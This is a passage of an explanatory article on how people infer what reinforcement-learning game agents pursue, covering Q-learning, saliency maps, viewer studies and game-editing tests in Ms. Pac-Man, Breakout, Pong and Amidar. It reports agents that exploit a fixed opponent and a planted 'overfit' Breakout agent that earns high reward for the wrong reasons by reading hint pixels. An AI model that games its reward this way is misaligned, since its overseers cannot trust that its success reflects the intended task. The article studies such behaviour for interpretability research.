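# What people believe a game-playing AI is pursuing after watching it play

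## How game-playing agents are trained, and how a viewer's beliefs about them are tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers often train agents on video games because a game provides a small world with fixed rules and a score. People who watch a trained agent play tend to form an opinion about what it is pursuing. In a game like Pac-Man, they might think it wants the dots or is scared of the ghosts. Since the late 2010s, experiments have tested such opinions, some held by members of the public and some by researchers. Most of this work belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to make agents' choices understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field.

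### What a Ms. Pac-Man agent receives and does

Many of the experiments use the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. A dot earns 10 points. A power pill earns 50 and briefly turns the ghosts blue. While they are blue, the character can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and then 1,600 points. A cherry that moves through the maze earns 100.

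In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the game from its screen images. The agent's input was the last four frames, because a single frame would not show which way anything was moving. They converted the frames to grey and shrank them to 84 by 84 pixels, giving 28,224 numbers in total. A human player sees the game in colour and can tell a ghost from a cherry, but the agent's input did not label either one. The agent chose one of nine joystick actions (eight directions or doing nothing), and the game repeated that action for four frames before the agent chose again.

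An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In these agents, the policy is encoded in the weights of a neural network, so nobody can look inside and find an instruction such as "avoid ghosts". A reward function returns a number after each action, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over a whole game. An action that earns nothing now may therefore be worth taking if it leads to reward later.

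That is why many agents work with Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking it now. A deep Q-network, the type of agent in several of the Ms. Pac-Man studies, is a neural network that takes in the screen and puts out one Q-value for each action; the agent then takes the action with the highest. (Other agents learn a policy more directly, and their networks put out a preference for each action.) Training corrects the estimates a little at a time, by a rule that Saulières gives as

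Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the current situation, a the action, r the reward that followed and s′ the next situation; "max" means the highest Q-value available in s′. The discount factor γ makes later reward count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for "left" is 2.0. The agent goes left, eats a dot for a reward of 1, and arrives at a spot where the best Q-value is 3.0. With γ at 0.9, the target for the estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, and with α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.17. If a ghost instead catches the character on that move and play ends, there is no reward and no next situation, so the target is 0 and the estimate drops from 2.0 to 1.8.

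After many such corrections, the agent keeps away from ghosts even if its reward function contains no penalty for meeting one, because being eaten cuts off future reward. Huber and colleagues make this point about agents trained without such a penalty. A viewer who says that such an agent "avoids ghosts" has described its play correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that anyone had trained it to do so.

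### Score, reward and goal

Viewers can easily confuse the score, which the game keeps, with the reward function, which researchers choose for training and which need not match the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an early work on learning Atari games from the screen, counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training, because the scale of scores varies so much from game to game. It then evaluated the agents on the unmodified games. DeepMind (2018) described the effect of this clipping in Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a dot and eating a ghost earn the agent the same reward, although the ghost is worth at least twenty times as many points. Someone who knows the point values and watches the agent pass up a blue ghost may well call it clumsy, even though the agent lost no more of its training reward than it would have by missing a dot.

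The third thing is the goal, meaning what the trained agent's behaviour is directed at. It can often be read off the reward function, but Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, caution that the reward function "only indirectly specifies the agent's goals", since the resulting strategy may surprise people even when it is the best one for that reward. Training may also leave the agent short of the best strategy. And an agent learns only from the situations it meets. If the dots in training always lay on the side away from the ghosts, heading for dots and heading away from ghosts would have earned the same reward, and training would not have favoured either. Most of the viewer studies nonetheless take the reward function, or the behaviour it was meant to produce, as the correct answer, which is open to dispute.

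### One stretch of play, several goals

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents by the same method, each on a different reward function. They wanted goals that would lead to visibly different play and that ranged from intuitive to perverse. The table lists the four reward functions, and its last two columns give the move one would expect in two invented scenes from an agent that had learned its task well. In the first scene, a ghost is closing in from behind, and there are dots and a power pill ahead. In the second, the character is at a fork between an empty corridor and a path that has dots with a ghost some distance beyond them.

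| Goal | Reward in training | Ghost behind, dots and pill ahead | Dots and a ghost one way, empty corridor the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Ahead | Towards the dots |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | +1 for each power pill, +1 for each blue ghost | Ahead | Depends on where the next pill is |
| Survive | +0.5 for each timestep alive | Ahead | Into the empty corridor |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each timestep alive | Back into the ghost | Towards the ghost |

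In the first scene, the agent runs from a ghost, which rules out only one of the four goals, trying to die. Staying alive seems the obvious goal to a viewer who sees only this scene, but an agent that only wants dots would make the same move, and so would one that is after power pills. The second scene separates surviving from eating dots, but in it the dot-eater and the agent that is trying to die go the same way. More footage helps only if it includes moments when the candidate goals call for different moves, so an hour of fleeing with dots ahead is hardly better evidence than a minute of it.

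An agent's limited ability also makes its goals harder to infer. Huber and colleagues describe a Pac-Man agent that, with a ghost nearby, does not take the shortest route to a pill in the corner of the maze. It may be avoiding the ghost, or it may have failed to learn the shortest route. Its play is consistent with both explanations, and removing the ghost to see whether the route changes would help distinguish them.

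People readily explain movement by purpose, usually without waiting for evidence of that purpose. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that we tend to ascribe intentions to autonomous agents as we do to humans. A study's wording can also encourage this. Participants in the survey for *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) were told that the Pac-Man agent picks the action for which it predicts the highest score, which is a fair plain-language account of a Q-value. They were also told that one agent "might care more" about normal pills and another about power pills.

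### What a saliency map shows

Several of the studies show viewers something besides the play, most often a saliency map, which is a heat map over the game screen that marks the regions to which the agent's output is most sensitive. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes the general procedure. Researchers alter part of the image, for instance by blurring a small patch or painting over an object with the background colour, then run the network again and measure how much its output changes. The map is bright where the output changes a lot. Other methods use the network's internal calculations to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the result.

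If a ghost is bright on the map, changing its pixels would change the network's output a good deal. This would be equally consistent with an agent running from the ghost and one chasing it. Atrey and colleagues point out that saliency methods were never designed to capture concepts such as "aiming", which viewers supply themselves when they interpret the bright patches. They also note that the game could never produce a screen with a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may be a poor guide to how it works on ordinary screens.

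Saliency maps are usually described as showing where the agent is "looking", as in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020). This description is unhelpful because a person's gaze is a strong hint of their intention, but the network takes in the whole screen at once and has no gaze to direct.

### Four ways to test a mental model

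A viewer's mental model of an agent is what they believe about it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines the term in this setting as basically "a user's understanding of the AI system". According to Anderson and colleagues, a good mental model lets a person make sense of what the system does, and a very good one lets them predict what it will do. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so the studies infer it from viewers' answers to tasks, four of which recur across studies.

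**Predicting the next action.** Researchers stop the game and ask viewers what the agent will do next. The pilot experiments in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) did this with Pac-Man and saliency maps. The answers are easy to mark by running the policy on the same screen. But viewers can often guess correctly. In a corridor with two ways to go, a viewer with no idea will be right about half the time. Towers and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection: training optimises an agent for reward over a whole episode, so its next action may reveal little about its long-term aim. In the first scene of the table, three viewers with different beliefs about the goal would all correctly predict "ahead". *How to Answer Why* (2020) similarly objects that the number of correct predictions does not show which errors a person's mental model contains.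 Hoffman and colleagues therefore advise asking for a confidence rating and a written reason with every prediction.

**Describing the strategy afterwards.** In Huber and colleagues' 2021 version, viewers watched clips of an agent, wrote a short description of its strategy, and chose up to three of six listed objects as most important to it. Free text can reveal misconceptions that researchers didn't think to ask about. But it takes a lot of work to score, and a fluent description may be wrong because people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. The object choices are much quicker to score, but they don't show how the viewer thinks the agent responds to each object. A viewer who picks "ghosts" may think the agent avoids them or seeks them out.

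**Choosing the better of two agents.** The viewer watches clips of two agents and says which one they would want to play on their behalf, sometimes with a small bonus for choosing correctly. Researchers can check the choice against the agents' average scores. The task resembles a decision people might really face, and it measures whether they trust the right agent. However, it is weak evidence of what they think the agents are pursuing. A viewer may choose correctly because one agent blunders less, without knowing what either is pursuing. Viewers who understand both agents may still choose wrongly because the task also requires knowledge of the game, as Huber and colleagues observe in *GANterfactual-RL*. In Pac-Man, for example, people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can make up the difference by eating blue ghosts.

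Towers and colleagues use the term "goal identification" for a test in which researchers train several agents in one game on different reward functions, show the viewer material from one of them, and ask which goal on a list it was trained on. The survey for *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a reduced Pac-Man with one ghost and one pill, and asked viewers whether an agent's objective was HUNT (eat the pill and then the ghost) or EAT (eat all the food). Random guessing would be right about half the time with two goals and a quarter of the time with four.

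Of the four tasks, this one most directly tests whether viewers can tell what the agent is pursuing. Setting it up takes a lot of work because, as Gyevnar and Towers note, it requires several reward functions and a trained agent for each. The list also helps viewers, who can reach the right answer by ruling out the other goals. Someone watching an unfamiliar agent has no such list, and the first goal they think of might not have been on it.

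Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because doing well on one task doesn't guarantee doing well on another. They cite older work in which people could control a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

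## Breakout agents that relied on hint pixels: early tests of saliency videos

Researchers' first impressions from watching their own agents play may be no better than anyone else's. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained agents that beat human scores at Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout by a wide margin, and formed a view of each agent's strategy from its play. They revised some of those views after watching videos with a saliency map over every frame. They then showed students similar videos of two Breakout agents, one of which they had deliberately given a flaw.

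### From a blurred patch to a heat map

Each agent was a single neural network with two kinds of output, called the actor and the critic. The actor scored each action, and the agent chose its move from these scores. The critic estimated the future reward from the current situation. Training used this estimate to improve the actor, but the agent did not use it to choose moves. The network received one 80-by-80-pixel greyscale frame at a time and had a memory that carried over information from earlier frames.

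Greydanus and colleagues mapped a frame by blurring a small round patch of it, running the network again and measuring how much the output changed. They repeated this every five pixels across the screen, for a total of 256 patches per frame. They then enlarged the grid of results to fit the game screen and laid it over the picture, in blue for the actor and red for the critic. They used a blur rather than a plain grey square because a square adds edges and a colour that the game never had. Blurring a Pong ball leaves it roughly where it was but gives the network less exact information about its position.

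The altered frame I′ is a mixture of two pictures:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here I is the original frame and A is a blurred copy of the whole frame. M is a mask with one number per pixel, close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fading to 0 around it, so the frame changes only near the patch. The saliency of the patch for the actor is

S = ½ Σ (u − u′)²

where u is the preference for an action on the original frame, u′ is the preference for the same action on the altered frame, and Σ adds up the results for all the actions. In words, it is half the sum of the squared changes. For the critic, it is half the squared change in its one estimate.

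In an invented Pong frame, the network's preferences are 2.0 for "up", 0.5 for "down" and 1.0 for staying put. Blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The differences are 0.8, −0.6 and 0, their squares are 0.64, 0.36 and 0, and half the sum of the squares is 0.5, which is the ball's score. Blurring an empty corner changes only the first preference, from 2.0 to 1.9, which gives a score of 0.005. The ball scores a hundred times as high as the corner. That seems right, because when the preferences are converted into probabilities, blurring the ball cuts the chance of "up" from 63% to 37%.

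But the formula can also produce a bright patch over an object that does not affect the decision. Suppose a blur over the opponent's paddle raises all three preferences by 1. The saliency there is 1.5, three times that of the ball, but the probabilities do not change because they depend only on the gaps between the preferences. Squaring also removes the sign of each change, so the map does not show whether an object raised or lowered the preference for an action.

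*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) found evidence that counting every action is a weakness. The researchers took deep Q-networks trained on four Atari games and replaced the learned weights of the output layer with random numbers. That layer has the most direct effect on which action the agent chooses, so a faithful saliency map should have changed a great deal. The maps made with this formula changed much less than those from a similar method that follows only the chosen action. When the researchers altered the formula to count only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the layer's learned weights.

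### Kill shots, targets and tunnels

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues thought from watching it play that it had learned to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. While the ball was approaching the agent, little was bright except the agent's own paddle, and even the ball was dark. After the kill shot, only the ball was bright. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the fixed rules by which the ball and the opponent move. In their view, it had found a precise series of actions that almost always won the point and had "overfit to the particular opponent".

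The maps don't establish this second, less flattering reading of the agent, which is also compatible with the first. If the opponent follows fixed rules, the same routine will draw it to the bottom of the screen every time, so an agent that lures its opponent is exploiting those rules too. The ball may also have been dark because the researchers blurred only the current frame, and the network could still have had the ball's earlier positions and speed in memory. In a rough test of memory, they shrank its contents by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball met the paddle, though they cautioned that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

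In a 2017 workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues wrote that little besides the paddle was salient "probably because" the ball and the opponent were deterministic. They dropped the "probably" in the 2018 version, although they had not done a new experiment on the point.

They could have tested both readings by changing the game. If they had held the opponent's paddle at the top of the screen, an agent that aims according to the opponent's position should have aimed elsewhere, while an agent replaying a routine should have played as before. Such tests can contradict a plausible saliency map. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that a Pong agent with sensible-looking maps could no longer catch the ball once they hid the opponent.

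In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens. The researchers could not tell from the play whether their agent was aiming at individual aliens or just firing at dense groups of them. In the videos, a particular alien lit up on the actor's map, the agent shot at it, and the critic's map then lit up in the same place. They called this "a sophisticated aiming strategy". That is a reasonable guess, and easier to believe than the Pong reading because the alien lit up before the shot. But they don't report how often a highlighted alien was the next one hit, or how often the agent shot one that had not lit up.

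In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, after which the ball bounces around behind it and quickly destroys many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues expected likely tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the far left of the wall suddenly became salient and stayed so for about 70 frames, and they inferred that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

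The bright region was on the critic's map, which weakens the inference that the agent was aiming for the tunnel. The critic estimates future reward, and a nearly finished tunnel means more points are coming whether or not the agent is aiming for it. A critic that had only learned that tunnels are valuable could therefore produce the same map. Atrey and colleagues later tested a version of the tunnel reading by moving the bricks. They also surveyed such claims and found eight by Greydanus and colleagues about these three games, none of which had been tested with an experiment.

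The researchers also used the maps to find out why some agents played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to be tracking the corridors that the character had already cleared, as a stand-in for its position, while the maps didn't highlight the ghosts. The researchers then checked the reward function and noticed that being caught by a ghost brought a reward of zero. They suggested that this gave the agents too little to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that Huber and colleagues trained without a penalty did learn to avoid ghosts. Still, the researchers had used the maps to find something they could check, which is safer than inferring an agent's strategy from them.

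For the three strong agents, the researchers had watched saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes and noted whatever stood out. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such qualitative, case-by-case use of saliency maps as prone to "post-hoc storytelling and confirmation bias". They instead added up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 screens and repeated the measurement throughout training. In Breakout, saliency moved early on from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle, which fits what Greydanus and colleagues had seen in frames from different stages of training. Later, the bricks regained about 60% of the saliency in deep Q-networks but had only about 20% in two kinds of actor-critic agent. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the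 deep Q-networks' scores collapsed and the actor-critic agents' scores held up, as one would expect from the measurements.

### An agent that could read off the answer

Nobody knew for certain what the Pong agent's moves depended on, so nobody could check the researchers' interpretations of them. Greydanus and colleagues therefore built a case in Breakout where they knew the answer. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, showing the action that a strong "expert" agent was most likely to take. They then trained one agent to predict the expert's action from these frames, and a control agent to do the same from frames whose hint pixels had random values. The control agent had to use the ball, paddle and bricks to predict the action, while the other agent could read it from the hint pixels. The researchers called the agent with the informative hints "overfit", meaning that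 it earned a high reward for the wrong reasons.

The researchers stopped training after 3 million frames, by which time all the agents were scoring at or above human level. They could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, because both had learned to copy the same expert and made much the same moves. The difference would show only if the hints indicated one move and the game required another, which never happened in ordinary play. Watching for longer would not have helped, as with the Pac-Man agents that flee a ghost for different reasons.

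In all three games, the saliency maps distinguished the overfit agents, whose maps were bright at the hint pixels, from the control agents, whose maps centred on the game itself. The researchers could check this result because they had planted the hints, and the workshop version says that checking the maps was one purpose of the exercise. It also calls the example "good, although contrived". The researchers could also have scrambled the hints while the overfit agent played to see whether its score fell, but the paper reports no such test.

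This test did not measure whether viewers could identify an agent's goal. Both agents had learned by imitation rather than from reward, with the same training objective of predicting the expert's actions, and they differed in the information they used. Knowing what information an agent uses matters for predicting what it will do on an unfamiliar screen, but a viewer could identify that information correctly and still not know what the agent was pursuing.

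### What 31 students made of the two agents

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of two agents playing Breakout, one overfit and one control, and answered multiple-choice questions, including which agent had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps added and answered again. The student counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

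| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18 students) |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% (15 students) | 25.8% (8 students) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5 students) | 16.1% (5 students) |

Without the maps, slightly more of the students who chose an agent were wrong than right, about what guessing would produce. With the maps, the control agent gained seven votes and the overfit agent lost seven. Students generally wrote that they had switched after seeing that the overfit agent attended mostly to "the green dots".

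The researchers also asked the students which piece of visual information each agent mainly used. From the plain video, 67.7% said that the overfit agent used the ball, as one would expect of a person playing Breakout. With the maps, the same share said that it used the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3% with the maps. The researchers thought this was probably because the maps also lit up the paddle and the bricks.

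With the maps, 21 students named the hint pixels as the overfit agent's main source of information, but only 18 judged the control agent more robust. At least three students therefore recognized what the overfit agent was using without concluding that the control agent was more robust. A heat map can show viewers the right part of the screen, but they still have to work out what it means for the agent's play.

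The design leaves several other explanations for the improvement. The students always saw the maps second, after they had watched both agents and answered the questions once. Some may have improved because they were watching again, and others may have changed their answers because they took the new material as a hint that they should. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much of the change came from the maps. The sample was also small. With 31 people, the margin of error on the 58.1% is about 17 percentage points either way. The paper gives only totals, so the seven-vote gain could be seven people switching to the control agent, or ten switching to it and three switching away. Every student also judged the same pair of agents in the same game, so the result may depend partly on those particular clips.

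The choice of flaw matters more than the number of students. The researchers planted it in a fixed spot at the top of the screen, where nothing in the game distracts from it, and saliency maps are made to show spots. A student could see that one agent's map was bright on some dots and the other's was not without understanding Breakout. A map would be much less help to a viewer who was wrong about whether an agent was chasing a ghost or running from it. The survey is fair evidence that saliency videos can expose an agent that depends on something it shouldn't, at least when that thing is easy to see, but little evidence that they help people understand an agent's strategy.

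### Good objects, bad objects and 40 Pac-Man viewers

In the same year, Rahul Iyer and colleagues tried a different kind of map on a more ordinary case, an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man with no planted flaw. Their *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* introduced object saliency, which measures the influence of whole objects instead of patches. A program first finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with small pictures of each type. It then paints over one object with the background colour, as if the object were not there, and runs the network again. The saliency of the object is

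w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where s is the original screen, s′ is the screen without the object, and a is the action the agent chose. Suppose the Q-value of "right" is 5.0. If it falls to 4.2 when the cherry disappears, the cherry's saliency is +0.8, and the paper would call it a "good" object. If it rises to 5.9 when a ghost disappears, the ghost's saliency is −0.9, and the ghost is a "bad" object. Keeping the sign is a real advantage over the squared formula, since it separates things that raise the agent's estimate of future reward from things that lower it.

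But an object can raise or lower the estimate without being a reason for the move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) makes this objection to both formulas with a chess position in which White's best move uses a bishop to trap two enemy pieces. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever the move, so both methods mark the queen as important.

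The researchers then gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 skilled players. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 41% with maps from the squared formula, 25% with maps from the object formula, and 72% with maps from the researchers' own method, which discounts such general effects. (The paper's text describes the object-formula maps as marginally better than none, but its figures contradict this.) Finding a good chess move differs from understanding an agent, but the result suggests that an unhelpful map can be worse than none.

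Iyer and colleagues recruited 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh, showed them the material on a projector and had them write their answers on paper. The agent was a deep Q-network. Unusually, it received not only the screen image but also extra layers marking where each type of object was, so the objects were already labelled for it. Its training also kept the relative sizes of the rewards, so a cherry was still worth more than a dot.

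In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip twice, then saw three frames of object saliency and had to say whether they came from that clip. In half of the 20 trials, the frames came from a different clip, in which the character was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so people could not succeed just by checking its location. Participants were right 61.0% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. The group did better than its individual members. When one matching and one non-matching trial were compared at random, the matching trial had received more "match" answers about 81% of the time.

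This shows that the maps contained information about the play that people could use, though most got only a little from it. It does not show that anyone understood the agent, because a person can match the layout of bright and dark shapes to a clip without knowing why the agent moved as it did.

Participants who answered "match" also had to explain the character's move, and the instructions invited them to describe its purpose. The paper's example is that the character "moved up to eat more energy pellets while avoiding the ghost". The researchers planned to measure how well these explanations agreed with the maps, but they report no numbers.

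In the second task, participants watched a new clip that stopped just before an important choice, then predicted the next move. Before predicting, half saw three ordinary screenshots of the last moments, and the other half saw the same moments as object saliency maps. Over 10 trials, the people with maps were right 58.0% of the time and the people with screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. This comparison is cleaner than the one in the Breakout survey, because separate groups saw the two kinds of material and neither started with an advantage. However, the maps left out the maze walls and did not identify the objects, so they removed some information as well as adding some. The researchers also thought that the training had been too short.

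The results varied greatly between trials, which the averages don't show. The screenshot group did better on one trial and the map group on two, although none of the three differences would remain significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons. In one of these three trials, the agent was heading down and could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. It continued down. Of the people with screenshots, 75% predicted that it would go for the cherry, and all but one of the group's explanations mentioned the cherry. Of the people with maps, 60% predicted that it would continue down, and they pointed to the dark marks below, which were the dots.

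The people with screenshots reasoned sensibly from the rules of the game, in which a cherry is worth ten dots, and assumed the agent valued cherries the same way. The researchers admit that it is "tempting to interpret its actions in human terms", and they had asked the screenshot group to do so. On this screen, the map helped people avoid this assumption, possibly because it hid that one of the objects was a cherry.

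## Breakout tunnels and Amidar enemies: testing researchers' readings of saliency maps

Researchers also use saliency maps to explain agents to one another in published papers. In a 2020 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Atrey and colleagues counted how often anyone had tested such explanations. They then tested three themselves by changing the game and measuring the effect on the maps.

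### Forty-six claims, three with experiments

They searched 90 papers that cited one of four types of saliency map. Two of the types were the blurred-patch maps of Greydanus and colleagues and the object maps of Iyer and colleagues. The others were Jacobian maps, which estimate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's output, and maps from networks with a built-in "attention" step that gives some parts of the screen more weight. Eleven of the papers used a map as evidence of what an agent was doing, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with any further experiment.

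Some of the claims would be hard to test at all. In the game Seaquest, for example, a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies, and *Graying the black box* (2016), by Tom Zahavy and colleagues, describes a diver as "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". The shot is visible, but Atrey and colleagues could think of no observation that would show the "misunderstanding" to be false. An agent that fires at everything and has never learned to tell divers from enemies would produce the same shots, and quite possibly the same saliency map. Replacing the diver with an enemy would test only the narrower claim that the agent fires equally often at both.

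In Enduro, the player has to overtake a set number of cars each day. Zhao Yang and colleagues noticed in 2018 that saliency moved from the road to the car counter when 13 cars remained, and wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Editing the counter could show whether it affects the agent's driving, but not whether the agent was celebrating.

Researchers tested three of the claims with experiments that took little work. Raghuram Annasamy and Katia Sycara suspected from their saliency maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route. The agent left the pellet and moved as it had in training. They also turned a triangular formation of Space Invaders ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, although it could no longer clear the ships from there. Christian Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had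 not learned to surface for air. They watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

The survey isn't a good estimate of how often the field tests its claims, because two papers supply more than half of the 46 claims it lists. Yang and colleagues made 17 of them, and Greydanus and colleagues made eight. Still, nine of the eleven papers included no experiment on any of their claims.

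### From an interpretation to a prediction

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in the same form:

{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

The concept is something a person can point to on the screen, such as the bricks. The representation is what the network has learned to compute from the pixels, and the behaviour is a pattern of actions over many frames. For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that the salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Researchers can observe the saliency and the behaviour, but they have to infer the representation. If the agent has learned to identify tunnels, they can predict what should happen when the tunnel is somewhere else.

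To test the prediction, they have to change the tunnel's position without changing too much else. The paper sorts changes into three kinds:

| Kind of intervention | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept being studied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Blurring a patch of the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring the Breakout wall |
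| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player's character elsewhere |

Most saliency methods rely on distortions. In research on causation, a "fat-hand" change is one that affects more than the researcher intended, like a thick finger hitting two keys. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an agent responds to one enemy and moves the character next to that enemy. This also changes the character's distance from every other enemy, so if the agent responds differently, any of these changes could be the reason.

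Which intervention to use depends on the concept being tested. Mirroring only the wall keeps the tunnel but changes its position relative to the ball and paddle. A researcher who thinks that relative position matters has to mirror the wall, ball and paddle together.

Such changes were impractical in the standard Atari test environment, which runs the original games and doesn't give researchers a usable description of which objects are where. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (*ToyBox*, 2018) therefore rewrote some of the games from scratch. By the following year, the collection included Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game at any point, export its state, edit it and resume play (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, *Toybox*, 2019). The game then draws the new screen itself, so nothing has to be blurred or painted over. Tosch, Clary and colleagues trained agents on both the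 original and the rewritten games, and the scores in Breakout and Amidar were similar.

Atrey and colleagues used one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, both trained with an actor-critic method called A2C. They made Jacobian, blurred-patch and object saliency maps of edited screens. An agent may never have seen a given screen in training, even if the game can produce it, and this matters for all three of their tests.

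### Moving the Breakout tunnel

The researchers started from a Breakout frame in which the gap in the wall was bright on the saliency map. They slid the bricks sideways in one version and mirrored them in another. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, and mirroring all three. If the agent had learned to identify tunnels, the bright patch should have moved with the gap and stayed about as bright.

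The gap was dimmer on the saliency map when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right, and mirroring the scene did not mirror the map. The researchers concluded that the gap's brightness depended heavily on its position on the screen, and that neither the presence of a tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle could explain it.

This rules out the idea that the network responds the same way to a tunnel anywhere in the wall. But the agent may have learned about tunnels on one side only. Zahavy and colleagues described a Breakout agent that always dug its tunnel on the left and, once it started, kept going until it finished. An agent like that would have little chance to learn what a tunnel on the right looks like. A viewer who said it was aiming for the tunnel could be right about every ordinary game and wrong only about an edited one. The paper's wording, that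 the popular hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels", allows for this.

The hypothesis also includes a behaviour, hitting the ball towards the tunnel, but the researchers measured only saliency and didn't report where the agent sent the ball on the edited screens. It might have aimed at the mirrored tunnel even though the gap was dim on the saliency map, or ignored the original tunnel even though the gap was bright.

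Foley and colleagues had already tested the behaviour of two agents trained by a different method (PPO), one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel that one more hit would complete. They gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play, and repeated each test 30 times. An agent that had learned to exploit tunnels should have completed the tunnel quickly in any column.

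Instead, the median time to hit the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. The agent with less training tended to hit the ball to the right side of the screen, and the other agent to the centre column, regardless of where the unfinished tunnel was. Tosch and colleagues reported a similar pattern in an agent trained for 50 million steps. It cleared one central column very quickly, the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left more slowly, and the rest most slowly.

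These results suggest how an agent could appear to aim for tunnels without doing so. If it keeps hitting the ball to one place, it will eventually make a hole there, and the next shots will go through. In ordinary play, the tunnel is always at the spot the agent keeps hitting, so a viewer can't tell whether it is aiming for the tunnel or the spot. Dmitry Nikulin and colleagues, who made one of the claims in the survey, had guessed the same about another Breakout agent, which they thought "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already".

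Poor aim could explain some of the slow times. When Foley and colleagues left only one brick on the screen, the agents again took far longer to hit it in some positions than in others. An agent that aimed for a tunnel but kept missing would also have been slow. But it should have changed where it sent the ball when the tunnel moved, and these agents hardly did.

### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

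In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the character has to cover every path on a grid while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score display was often as bright as the character on their saliency maps. This is odd, because a person would have little reason to check the score when deciding where to move.

Amidar is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same results. An agent that has memorised a route will therefore have the same score at the same point every time, and could use the score to tell where it is on the route. The researchers hypothesised that the agent used the score to guide its movement around the board and so followed similar paths in every game.

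They tested this by displaying false scores in four ways, running each 50 times and following the first 1,000 timesteps. If the brightness of the score reflected how the agent was using it, false scores that disrupted the agent's play should also have changed the brightness. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness, both compared with an unaltered game. A value of 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

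| Displayed score | Object maps | Blurred-patch maps | Jacobian maps |
|---|---|---|---|
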